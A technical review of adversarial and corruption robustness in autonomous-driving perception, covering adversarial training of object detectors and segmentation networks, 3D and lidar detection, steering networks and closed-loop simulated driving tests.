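The original evaluation of AARD reported an AP50 of 41.5 under the attack on classes. Li and colleagues measured 0.7 with the original code and weights, changing only the size of the PGD steps. They found that the added network recognised only large perturbations, and that several small updates got past it. AARD had seemed to give robustness with almost no loss of clean performance, which should itself have raised doubts. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still relies on the original evaluation when it ranks the method, which it calls RobustDet, above MTD and CWAT.

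MTD and CWAT give real robustness, but no more than plain adversarial training on the total loss. In the toy detector with a distance output, training against attacks on the total loss left classification almost unprotected. This problem seems smaller on real detectors, perhaps because the gradients of the two tasks conflict less over millions of pixels.

### Starting from a robust backbone

All three earlier methods started from a backbone trained in the standard way on ImageNet and used adversarial training only on the detection data. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and VOC has 16,551 training images, far fewer than ImageNet. Li and colleagues therefore started from a ResNet-50 that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then adversarially trained the whole detector without changing its structure, using one tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone.

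The low learning rate is essential. These AP50 scores are for Faster R-CNN on VOC, with adversarial training and the same optimiser, AdamW, in every row:

| Backbone at the start | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Attack on classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Robust | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

Fine-tuning at the full learning rate removes most of the robust backbone's advantage, even though the detector is trained on attacked images throughout. Freezing the backbone preserves its robustness but stops it from adapting to the new task. When Li and colleagues trained a detector with a standard backbone for ten times as long, its robustness levelled off well below that of a detector with a robust backbone.

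The recipe needs little compute because it uses "free" adversarial training, with four repeats of each batch. Ten-step PGD training took about ten times as long and gave almost the same result, 68.9 clean and 32.4 under attack. Repeating each batch twice gave 75.7 clean and 25.7 under attack. This may be the better choice for a car whose inputs are mostly unperturbed, since the clean score is less than five points below the standard detector's. An engineer can also skip the slow adversarial pretraining of the backbone, because several groups have published robust backbones.

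The robust backbone raised AP50 under attack by 4.5 points on SSD and by 13.2 on Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain to Faster R-CNN's higher input resolution, which is encouraging for driving. But the two detectors also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

They repeated the experiment with perturbations of up to 4/255 on COCO, a harder set of everyday photographs with 80 classes. Each table cell gives AP50 on clean images, then AP50 under the attack on classes. FCOS predicts boxes in a single stage, and DN-DETR uses a transformer.

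| Detector | Standard training | Adversarial, standard ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The three detectors have very different heads but score within three points of each other under attack. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T, which is similar in size, adds four to seven points. ConvNeXt-T is also the more robust classifier, with 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet against 36.4% for the ResNet-50. So progress on robust classifiers carries over to detectors, at least when the detector also has adversarial training. Li and colleagues then moved computation from the heads to the backbone, which raised AP50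 by about one point on clean images and by one or two under attack, without slowing the detectors down.

Both adversarial training and attacks reduce detection accuracy proportionally more on small objects than on large ones. On the stricter COCO score, which averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, Faster R-CNN with standard training gets 24.3 on small objects and 52.6 on large ones. With adversarial training and the robust ResNet-50, the clean scores are 15.0 and 40.7, a loss of 38% on small objects and 23% on large ones. Under attack, they fall to 5.6 and 22.2, and most of the errors are missed objects and boxes drawn around empty background. In a road scene, the small objects include distant pedestrians and cyclists, which the car has to detect early.

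Sharing backbones can also make detectors easier to attack. Li and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one detector harmed another more when both had the same type of backbone, even if their heads differed. An attacker who guesses which public backbone a carmaker started from may not need access to the finished detector.

*LipSSD* (2026), which builds a detector with a Lipschitz constraint, argues more generally that adversarial training of a detector depends on the chosen attack, budget and loss, so the robustness may not carry over to other attacks or architectures. Li and colleagues tested three attacks, but all were versions of PGD with the same ℓ∞ budget.

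### Can fine-tuning on clean images keep the robustness?

Training a detector without any attack would take even less compute. Awais, Lyu and colleagues (*FROD*, 2023) first tried replacing the standard backbone of RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, with a robust one and training on clean VOC images. Clean AP50 fell from 64.8 to 59.6. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, AP50 was 0.39, compared with 0.01 for the standard backbone. The robust backbone had lost nearly all its robustness during ordinary fine-tuning.

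Two changes recovered much of the lost robustness. The researchers retrained at most one of the backbone's four blocks of layers, because robustness fell steadily as they retrained more. They also let batch normalisation adapt to the new images. A batch normalisation layer rescales each feature using a mean and variance recorded during training, and detector code usually freezes these values at those from ImageNet. Updating them instead raised the modified detector's score from 64.1 to 67.1 on clean images and from 10.2 to 20.3 under attack.

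A second version, FROD-DAT, adds an imitation loss that keeps the backbone's features close to those of a frozen copy. It also switches to single-step adversarial training after 30 of the 50 epochs. The AP50 scores are for RetinaNet on VOC.

| Training | Clean | PGD on classes | PGD on boxes | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1 |
| MTD, fast version | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 2.78 |
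| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 13.47 |
| FROD | 67.1 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 1 |
| FROD-DAT | 64.8 | 25.2 | 41.9 | 1.91 |

The paper's text says FROD outperforms CWAT under PGD, but its results put FROD about two points lower, both here and on COCO (12.1 against 14.2). FROD still nearly matches CWAT's robustness, with a much better clean score and no extra training time. The imitation loss seems to contribute little by itself, since runs that used it without adversarial training scored only 9 to 10 under attack.

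The attack description gives ten PGD steps but no step size, the setting that exposed AARD, so these figures need more caution than those of Li and colleagues. The only case both studies tested is Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 on VOC at 8/255. FROD-DAT scored 66.9 on clean images and 25.0 under ten-step PGD, while the recipe of Li and colleagues scored 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under 20 steps. Since free adversarial training takes about as long as standard training, there seems to be little reason to leave the attack out of training. FROD is mainly useful as a warning that fine-tuning a downloaded robust backbone in the usual way will probably produce an ordinary, fragile detector.

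*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Robust CLIP, an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder for vision-language models that is intended to pass its robustness on to downstream tasks. The FROD results suggest that whether it does depends on how much later training changes the encoder.

### Robust weights and clean detection

Li and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether robust weights are a better starting point than standard weights for ordinary tasks. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the whole network gave 98.70% clean accuracy with robust weights and 97.72% with standard weights. The gap was much larger when only a new final layer was trained, at 95.50% against 81.29%. Salman and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network learn more general features, although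 it lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself.

Faster R-CNN detectors trained on VOC and COCO had higher AP on both datasets when they started from the best robust backbone than from a standard one. The detectors themselves had standard training and were scored on clean images. This is evidence that robust weights can help ordinary detection, but it doesn't show that the resulting detectors resist attacks, and FROD's results suggest they would not.

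The gain on clean images is also uncertain. Salman and colleagues tried twelve levels of robustness on VOC and compared the best with a single standard backbone. Awais and colleagues saw clean performance fall when they simply replaced a standard backbone with a robust one. On COCO detection, a published baseline that started from a slightly different standard ResNet-50 scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust model. A driving team seeking this gain would have to search for the right level of robustness, because the best level varied widely between datasets and was often low.

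### Segmentation needs stronger attacks

An attack on a segmentation network has to change 100,000 or more pixel labels at once. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains that PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss does this badly because it focuses mostly on pixels the network already gets wrong. If a pixel's correct class has probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$. A misclassified pixel with $p = 0.01$ therefore has a weight of 0.99 in the gradient, while a correctly classified pixel with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of only 0.10.

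Croce and colleagues use three other losses. One ignores pixels that are already wrong. Another does the same but gives rare classes more weight. The third is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the prediction is from the correct label. Its slope has size

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1+p}{p}$$

which is 0.023 for the wrong pixel and 0.034 for the correct one, so the pixel that still matters now has the larger say. Each attack also starts with twice the allowed budget and shrinks it in stages, because PGD sometimes got stuck at the final size. Their combined attack, SEA, runs 300 iterations with each loss and keeps the worst results.

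On VOC, a network trained with DDC-AT, an earlier defence, classified 7.1% of pixels correctly at 2/255 under one published attack and 0.2% under SEA. The older attacks make even a robust network look more robust than it is. At 12/255, one of Croce and colleagues' own networks scored 56.6% and 45.3% under two older attacks and 28.1% under SEA.

The lesson about backbones holds here too. Croce and colleagues trained UPerNet, a segmentation network, on a ConvNeXt-T backbone with a training budget of 4/255. The figures are pixel accuracy, then mean IoU, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over all classes. ADE20K is a varied set of indoor and outdoor scenes.

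| Data and backbone | PGD steps, epochs | Clean | SEA at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard | 2, 50 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 |
| VOC, robust | 2, 50 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 |
| VOC, standard | 2, 300 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 |
| VOC, robust | 5, 50 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
| ADE20K, standard | 5, 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 |
| ADE20K, robust | 5, 128 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 |

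With two attack steps and 50 epochs, whether training works at all depends on the backbone. A standard backbone needs six times as many epochs to catch up. On VOC, the robust network loses only about one point of clean pixel accuracy, much less than the detectors lose. Li and colleagues found the same benefit in panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects. Their network scored 20.6 on the usual quality measure under their strong attack, while an earlier robust network scored 15.9 under a weaker attack.

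Pixel accuracy can understate the errors that matter most in driving. On ADE20K, the attack lowers the robust network's pixel accuracy by about a fifth but its mean IoU by nearly half, from 31.7 to 17.2. Large regions such as sky and walls dominate pixel accuracy, while mean IoU counts every class equally. In a street scene, road and buildings fill most of the image and a cyclist fills very little, so a network under attack could keep a high pixel accuracy while mislabelling the cyclist.

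Neither VOC nor ADE20K is a driving dataset, but *Safety in Embodied AI* lists a driving example, in which Blazevic and colleagues trained lane detectors against adversarial perturbations. Massena and colleagues used a Lipschitz constraint on their Cityscapes network instead of adversarial training.

### Detecting objects in three dimensions

A car needs to know how far away objects are, so its detectors place boxes around them in three-dimensional space. Many camera systems first combine their images into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked such systems on nuScenes, a driving dataset with six camera images per scene. All the detectors had ordinary training.

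The score in the table, NDS, runs from 0 to 100 and combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The attacked score is the average NDS under PGD attacks on pixels and patches placed on objects, at several strengths.

| Detector | How it works | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Each image separately | 39.5 | 13.4 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | Bird's-eye view with estimated depth | 37.7 | 10.7 |
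| BEVDepth, ResNet-50 | The same, with depth learned from lidar | 40.6 | 14.9 |
| DETR3D | Bird's-eye view without depth estimates | 42.2 | 17.6 |
| BEVFormer-Base | Without depth estimates, one frame | 41.3 | 15.9 |
| BEVFormer-Base | The same, with past frames, all attacked | 51.8 | 14.5 |
| BEVDepth4D, ResNet-50 | BEVDepth with a past frame, left clean | 48.4 | 21.4 |

The attacked scores come from a small subset of the data and the clean scores from the full validation set, so the size of each drop is only approximate. The attacks were fairly mild on average, yet every detector lost more than half its score. The largest change allowed was 5, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, and the pixel attacks changed values by 0.1 per step for between 1 and 50 steps. A ten-step attack therefore moves a pixel value by at most 1 from its randomly perturbed start.

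Design changes that require no extra computation during training help a little. BEVDepth differs from BEVDet only in how it learns depth, and it scores about 40% higher under attack. Using a bird's-eye view makes little difference against attacks that target an object's class, but against attacks that target its position, BEVDepth scores 53% higher than a comparable detector that works on single images. Showing rare classes more often during training raised DETR3D's score under attack by about 11%.

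The effect of using past frames depends on how many frames the attack alters. If it alters only the current frame, using features from the clean previous frame raises BEVDepth's score from 14.9 to 21.4. If it alters every frame, BEVFormer does worse with memory than without, because errors build up in its stored features. Attacks on every frame are more realistic for a sticker on a parked van, which stays in view for several seconds. A good result against single-frame attacks could therefore overstate how well a model would handle such a sticker.

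Very little work seems to have been published on adversarial training for camera detectors of this kind. The recipe of Li and colleagues should apply, since these detectors also start from ImageNet backbones. However, these detectors process six images at a time, and often several frames, so each attack step takes more computation.

Lidar data are points in space, so an attack moves, adds or removes points. Its limit has to be a distance or a number of points, rather than a change in pixel values such as 8/255. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) tested attacks on detectors using two driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo. Simple defences such as flipping the scene helped little once the attacker knew about them. The study proposes a form of adversarial training intended to balance accuracy and robustness.

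*ScAR* (Lu and Radha, 2023) found that detectors rely on the typical size of objects in their training data, so making an object slightly larger or smaller can mislead them. Small perturbations would not reveal this weakness, and the attack needs no access to the network. Training on rescaled objects improved robustness to the attack, and a driving team could add such examples without computing gradients.

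Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) report in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that recent lidar detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors, even though they detect objects more accurately. Detectors without anchors, the preset box shapes that older designs start from, did poorly.

### Noise, fog and snow

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues published an early benchmark for corrupted road images, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection: Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming*. They added artificial noise, blur, snow, fog and similar corruptions to VOC, COCO and the street scenes of Cityscapes. Standard detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their clean performance. Training on additional copies of the images, repainted in the style of artworks, improved robustness considerably. This takes little extra work, because an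 engineer can prepare the repainted images once and then train as usual.

Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of corruption and more kinds of network. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) provides a tool for testing detectors under FGSM, PGD and two families of corruptions. One family alters the flat image, and the other accounts for scene depth, so that fog, for example, hides distant objects more than near ones. The tool covers VOC, COCO and LVIS, none of which is a driving dataset. *RoboBEV* (2023) tests bird's-eye-view perception under corruptions.

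Adversarial training is much less certain to help a detector in bad weather than against attacks. On classifiers, it improved average performance on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but made performance on foggy images far worse. The reason may be that the network learns not to rely on faint edges, because an attack can erase them. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can darken the bright side of an edge by 8 brightness steps and brighten the dark side by 8, which erases any edge of up to 16 steps. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 40 steps darker than the road, and fog removes two thirds of the contrast, leaving a difference of about 13 steps. A standard detector may still use that edge to find the pedestrian, but an adversarially trained one has learned to ignore it. Adversarial training is more likely to help with faint sensor noise, which resembles the perturbations used in training.

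Adversarial training also has the drawback of lowering performance on clean images. On COCO, Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of 62.2 with standard training and 49.3 with adversarial training on the robust ResNet-50. Even if rain did not affect the robust detector at all, it would do better than the standard one only if rain reduced the standard detector's score by more than a fifth. Severe corruptions can reduce it that much, but most driving takes place in milder conditions.

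Methods that target the weather avoid this trade-off. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists several detectors, including IA-YOLO and BAD-Net, that learn to restore visibility or remove haze while learning to detect objects. For fog and snow, these detectors and low-compute augmentation look like better first choices than adversarial training.

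## Do robustly trained steering networks drive better or worse?

A steering network turns a camera image into a number, such as a steering angle or the curvature of the road ahead. In the most direct closed-loop comparison so far, these networks drove worse after adversarial training, and none drove safely after training against large perturbations. But the drives included no attacks, so the comparison measured only the harm that adversarial training does on ordinary images. Open-loop results are more mixed, and training on blurred, noisy or recoloured images has improved steering on clean ones.

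### Open-loop tests of lane and steering networks

Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, trained networks to find the centre of the car's own lane, given as a horizontal position in pixels. The method allows a tolerance around each label, because two people marking the same image can easily differ by 10 pixels. Training needs no attack. Instead, a program computes how low and how high the output could go if every feature in a late layer changed by up to a set amount. The loss is the square of the average distance by which these two bounds fall outside the tolerance. With a label of 600, a tolerance of 10 and bounds of 585 and 612, the lower bound is 5 pixels outside and the upper bound 2, so the average is 3.5 and the loss is 12.25.

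Cheng trained 20 baseline networks from different random seeds and trained the best six for ten more epochs with this loss. Average performance on clean images stayed about the same. Cheng then took images that a network had got exactly right and looked for the smallest FGSM step that moved the predicted lane centre by 80 pixels. In some of the six networks, many images needed a larger step after the robust training, while in at least one the step hardly changed. A team that trained only one pair of networks could therefore have concluded either that robust training helps or that it makes little difference. The comparison also lacks a control, because the baselines did not get ten extra epochs of standard training. FGSM is a weak attack, and Cheng calls the evaluation initial.

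*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested five attacks and four defences on three steering networks. The networks learned from 33,805 road images, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, with steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1. An attack counted as successful if it moved the predicted angle by more than 0.3. This threshold is demanding, because always predicting "straight ahead" gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.207 on the test images. An attack that moved the predicted angle by 0.2 on every frame would count as a failure.

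For one defence, the researchers retrained five versions of each network, each on a dataset with added images from one of the attacks. The table gives the range of results across the five versions.

| Network | Clean error before | Clean error after | Repeated FGSM before | Repeated FGSM after | Optimisation attack before | Optimisation attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, 6.3 million parameters | 0.106 | 0.112–0.116 | 31.8% | 11.2–16.0% | 99.3% | 90.3–99.6% |
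| Epoch, 33.6 million | 0.096 | 0.089–0.103 | 59.2% | 39.3–53.2% | 91.2% | 90.3–96.8% |
| VGG16, 68.2 million | 0.091 | 0.079–0.092 | 16.2% | 3.1–7.3% | 95.8% | 96.8–100% |

Retraining gave some protection against repeated FGSM and almost none against the optimisation attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the steering angle by a set amount. The other three attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. Two of those use a single perturbation for every image, which an attacker could prepare in advance.

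These failures do not show that PGD training would fail on steering networks. Deng and colleagues added a fixed set of attacked images to the training data instead of generating new attacks against the current weights at every update, as PGD training does. The attacks also differed in strength. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, repeated FGSM used an ε of 0.01, while one attack that used a generator network could change a pixel value by 0.3.

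Clean error rose in all five retrained versions of the smallest network and fell in four of the five versions of the largest. This fits the idea that robust networks need more parameters, but the evidence is weak because there were only three networks and they differed in design.

The best of the other defences compares the prediction for an image with the prediction for a simplified copy, and raises an alarm if they differ. It caught 78% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate, which is about one false alarm every second at 20 frames per second. Keeping the network secret from attackers helped more, since perturbations computed on one steering network succeeded against another only about 4% of the time on average, though the rate reached 30% for one pair.

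### Training on corrupted images

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) still trained on worst cases but replaced pixel attacks with nine simple corruptions: blur, noise, distortion, and shifts in six colour and brightness channels. In each round, a program found the severity of each corruption at which the network steered worst and added images corrupted at those severities to the clean ones. The network then finished training on clean images only.

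*AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022) simplified this by drawing the severity at random from a range that widens as training succeeds. It also attached a decoder, trained to reconstruct the clean image from the network's features, and removed it after training. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for the DAVE-2 architecture on one of the paper's four driving datasets. The unseen corruptions include snow, frost and fog.

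| Training | Clean | Combined corruptions | Unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.19 | 38.50 | 67.38 |
| AdvBN | 79.51 | 44.89 | 67.97 |
| Shen and colleagues | 87.35 | 53.74 | 78.49 |
| AutoJoin without the decoder | 88.30 | 62.96 | 81.09 |
| AutoJoin | 89.46 | 64.67 | 81.86 |

AdvBN, the method that uses gradients to find its perturbations, lost nearly seven points on clean images and gained almost nothing on the unseen corruptions. The methods based on simple corruptions improved on both. Most of AutoJoin's gain comes from the corrupted images, since removing the decoder reduces the gain by only one or two points. On another dataset, AutoJoin took 131 seconds per epoch and AugMix took 164.

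Villarreal and colleagues also report high scores under FGSM and PGD, but they tested their network on existing attack images, not on attacks designed against it. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, attacks made for one steering network rarely fooled another, so these scores are weak evidence of adversarial robustness. For an engineer worried about weather and camera faults, corruption training looks like the better choice, although nobody in these studies let the networks drive.

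### Does worst-case training move errors elsewhere?

A drop in average accuracy does not show when a controller will go wrong. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, define three patterns of error, using a threshold η above which a loss counts as an error:

- A transient error is a loss above η on one input and below η on every other input within a small distance of it.
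- A systematic error is a loss above η on every input.
- A conditional error is an average loss above η on one set of inputs and below η on all the rest.

A steering network makes a transient error when it misjudges a single frame, a systematic error when it always pulls left, and a conditional error when it fails only in tunnels. A transient error may barely change the car's path, because the network corrects it on the next frame. But in a network that switches a machine on and off, a transient error can start the machine at the wrong moment.

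The paper then generalises adversarial training to what it calls safety-domain training:

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}L(\theta,x,z_j)\right]$$

Each $D_j$ is a region of possible inputs and $z_j$ is the output required throughout it. If each region contains all the images within ε of one training image and we drop the first term, this becomes ordinary adversarial training.

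The main theorem is that the average loss outside the regions is at least as large as the average loss inside them. Training continues until the worst loss in any region is at most δ, so the average inside is at most δ. The researchers assume that the average training loss is at least δ, and that the loss on new data is at least as high as on training data. The overall average is then at least δ, and since the average inside is at most δ, the average outside must be at least δ. For example, if 30% of inputs lie inside the regions with an average loss of 0.05, and the overall average is 0.12, the average outside is 0.15.

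This compares the same network on two groups of inputs. It does not compare the network with one that had standard training, so it would hold even if robust training had reduced the loss everywhere. To argue that errors move, Lechner and colleagues must also assume that performance on one input does not depend on performance on distant inputs, and that retraining alone does not introduce errors. Under these assumptions, any input on which robust training makes the network worse must lie outside the regions but close to one of them.

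The first of these assumptions is doubtful, because a network uses the same weights for every image. Adversarial training can severely reduce accuracy on foggy photographs, which differ from clear ones by far more than 8/255. The argument is also hard to refute because it gives no value for "close". It is best read as a prediction about where errors may occur, which experiments have to test.

### A robot with a safety guarantee

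Lechner and colleagues tested the prediction on a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. A small network reads 541 laser distances and picks one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "forward". With standard training, it drove correctly in all seven test scenarios, but an attack could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. They then trained versions with a proof that they would never choose "forward" when readings in front of the robot fell below 20 centimetres.

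| Safety level | Readings that must rule out "forward" | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring readings under 20 cm, the others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One reading under 20 cm, the others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One reading under 20 cm, the others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only while moving forwards, near the edge of the forbidden region, and both failed when driving around boxes and along a narrow hallway. This is the conditional pattern expected from the argument. Each network has only one result per scenario, so the difference between five and four successes means little, but the fall from seven to zero is clear.

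In 2022, Lechner and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and wider networks. The baseline network, with 0.36 million parameters, was 83.2% accurate without a guarantee, 76.3% at level 2 and 51.8% at level 3. A network with 5.7 million parameters fell from 85.2% without a guarantee to 53.9% at level 3, so using 16 times as many parameters raised accuracy at that level by only about two points. A smoother activation function lowered accuracy by more than 20 points at levels 1 and 2, and stronger weight decay also tended to lower it. Earlier tests on the robot suggested that it needs at least 80% accuracy to drive acceptably, and no network with a guarantee reached that.

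The level 3 rule is much stricter than a budget of 8/255. One reading is below 20 centimetres and each of the others can be anything from 0 to 4 metres, so the network has to rule out "forward" based on one number in 541. The accuracy lost here is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a camera network would lose with a small pixel budget. An engineer could also get the same guarantee without retraining the network, by adding a few lines of code that block "forward" whenever a front reading is below 20 centimetres.

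### 400 simulated drives per network

Lechner and colleagues also ran the closed-loop driving test in their 2022 study. Using recordings of a person driving a car around a test track, they trained networks to predict the curvature of the road ahead from 160-by-48-pixel images. They trained every design at nine attack budgets, from 0 (standard training) to 8 steps per pixel value, using a repeated form of FGSM. They then let each network drive in VISTA, a simulator built on recorded driving data.

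Each combination of design and budget drove 400 times, with 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. The training data covered only summer and winter. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs, though their true crash rate could still be up to about 1.5%. With adversarial training at large budgets, no network drove safely even in these familiar conditions. Adversarial training also made every design worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. We would expect the opposite if robustness to pixel changes helped with new lighting or fallen leaves. As with fog, the reason may be that the networks learned to ignore faint edges.

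The study also tried several changes that had helped image classifiers:

- **Model size:** a convolutional network with 7.7 million parameters drove better at large budgets than the baseline, which had 0.44 million.
- **Architecture:** a vision transformer with 2.0 million parameters also beat the baseline at large budgets.
- **Weight decay:** making it five times stronger helped only at small budgets.
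- **Smoother activations:** networks with the SiLU function, which has no sharp corner, drove worse.
- **AWP:** the researchers trained networks with these weight perturbations but do not discuss how they affected the driving.

Even the larger convolutional network was small by the law of robustness. If we count every pixel value as an input dimension, its 7.7 million parameters can smoothly fit only about 330 of these images, or about 11 seconds of video at 30 frames per second.

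Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to ordinary performance still outweighs the improvements "by an order of magnitude". They are comparing the accuracy lost through adversarial training with the few points the newer methods won back. They could not compare crashes on ordinary drives with crashes under attack, because the simulator tests included no attacks.

The missing test hardly matters for a network that cannot drive safely on clean images. Suppose that a standard network never crashes on ordinary drives and always crashes under attack, while a robust one crashes on 10% of ordinary drives and 20% of attacked ones. The robust network then has fewer crashes overall only if attackers target more than 11% of all drives. The test matters more at budgets of 1 or 2, where the robust network may have few extra crashes on clean images.

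### Gesture networks that do better than the conclusion suggests

The follower robot's second network classifies camera images of its operator as "idle", "enable" or "disable". In the 2021 experiment, which covered seven scenarios, the network misclassified two gestures after standard training and two after adversarial training at a budget of 1. At a budget of 2, it misclassified 18, spread over all seven scenarios. Lechner and colleagues take this even spread as evidence that the errors are transient.

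However, the adversarial training had failed at that budget. The network classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, while always answering "idle" would score about 45%. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers of a standard ResNet-50, so those layers had to work with features that an attack could already distort. The 18 errors came after a failed training run, so they are little evidence about a network that has become robust.

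In 2022 they retrained all the layers of several pretrained networks, using five random seeds per network. They measured test accuracy on 459 newly collected clean images, and robust accuracy on the original validation images under repeated FGSM attacks at a budget of 8. Each cell below gives test accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Network | Standard | Budget 4 | Budget 4, AWP | Budget 8 | Budget 8, AWP |
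|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 24 million parameters | 93.5 / 2.3 | 68.6 / 77.0 | 67.7 / 75.0 | 51.8 / 60.7 | 41.4 / 47.6 |
| ResNet-152, 58 million | 87.2 / 4.4 | 50.8 / 52.6 | 67.3 / 78.0 | 41.7 / 44.5 | 41.7 / 44.2 |
| ViT-Small, 22 million | 94.1 / 0.8 | 75.2 / 72.3 | 85.5 / 58.3 | 41.1 / 43.9 | 66.6 / 61.4 |
| ViT-Base, 86 million | 82.3 / 11.7 | 76.0 / 67.1 | 84.6 / 59.0 | 54.6 / 48.0 | 80.0 / 76.0 |
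| ViT-Large, 304 million | 85.9 / 20.8 | 71.0 / 77.4 | 86.3 / 73.9 | 47.2 / 58.0 | 88.9 / 89.7 |

A network can score near 41% and 44% by answering "idle" to every input. Attacks cannot change its answers, but it is useless for driving, so the 44% robust accuracy of ResNet-152 at a budget of 8 is not a partial success.

The results for ViT-Large with AWP contradict the general conclusion that adversarial training does more harm than good. At a budget of 8, its test accuracy was 88.9%, three points higher than the same network with standard training, and its robust accuracy rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. Compared with ViT-Small, the best standard network, its test accuracy was 5.2 points lower and its robust accuracy about 89 points higher.

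The three-point gain over standard ViT-Large is less than twice its standard error, so it may be chance, but the 5.2-point loss against ViT-Small probably is not. The robust accuracy of 89.7% was measured on the validation images, and the clean accuracy of 88.9% on the test images. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so the validation images must have been easier. Robust accuracy on the test images is at most 88.9% and could be much lower. The researchers also did not test the networks with AutoAttack.

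Size alone did not help. Without AWP, ViT-Large scored only 47.2% on the test images at a budget of 8, and the ResNets still did poorly at that budget with AWP. Combining a large pretrained transformer with AWP worked on gestures, but the driving test did not include this combination, since its transformer was about 150 times smaller than ViT-Large. A car would also have to run such a large network many times a second.

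### Later and contrary results

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the driving test since 2023, but attacks have become stronger. *UniAda* (2026) attacks steering and acceleration together, and it caused an average steering error of 25.6 degrees on one end-to-end driving model. FGSM did the least damage of the four attacks it was compared with, which is another reason to distrust defences tested only with FGSM.

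In one closed-loop test, networks trained with adversarial defences drove better in lighting absent from their training data, the reverse of the night and autumn results in VISTA. *Using Adversarial Defense Methods to Improve the Performance of Deep-Neural-Network-Controlled Automatic Driving*, a University of Tartu thesis, describes the test, in which a Raspberry Pi computer steered a small physical car at 20 frames per second. A single student project is weaker evidence than hundreds of simulated runs per network, but it suggests that the harm in unfamiliar light may depend on the network, the budget or the surroundings.

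Adversarial training has worked better when the adversary changes the physical situation instead of the pixels. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trained an adversary to find pushes and other disturbances that make a four-legged robot fall. Further training against this adversary made the robot steadier, and it crossed terrain just as well as before. A robot trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons still fell when a learned adversary timed pushes within the same limit. Similarly, training with random noise does not protect image classifiers from FGSM.

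In driving simulators, the adversary can be another vehicle. *CAT* (2023) trains a driving policy against cars whose paths a program alters to provoke collisions, and reports safer driving in 100 test scenarios based on real traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) builds on this idea, and its policy completed 77% of the route on average in ordinary recorded traffic, compared with 67% for a policy trained with CAT. Their collision rates, 16% and 18%, were too close to show a clear difference.

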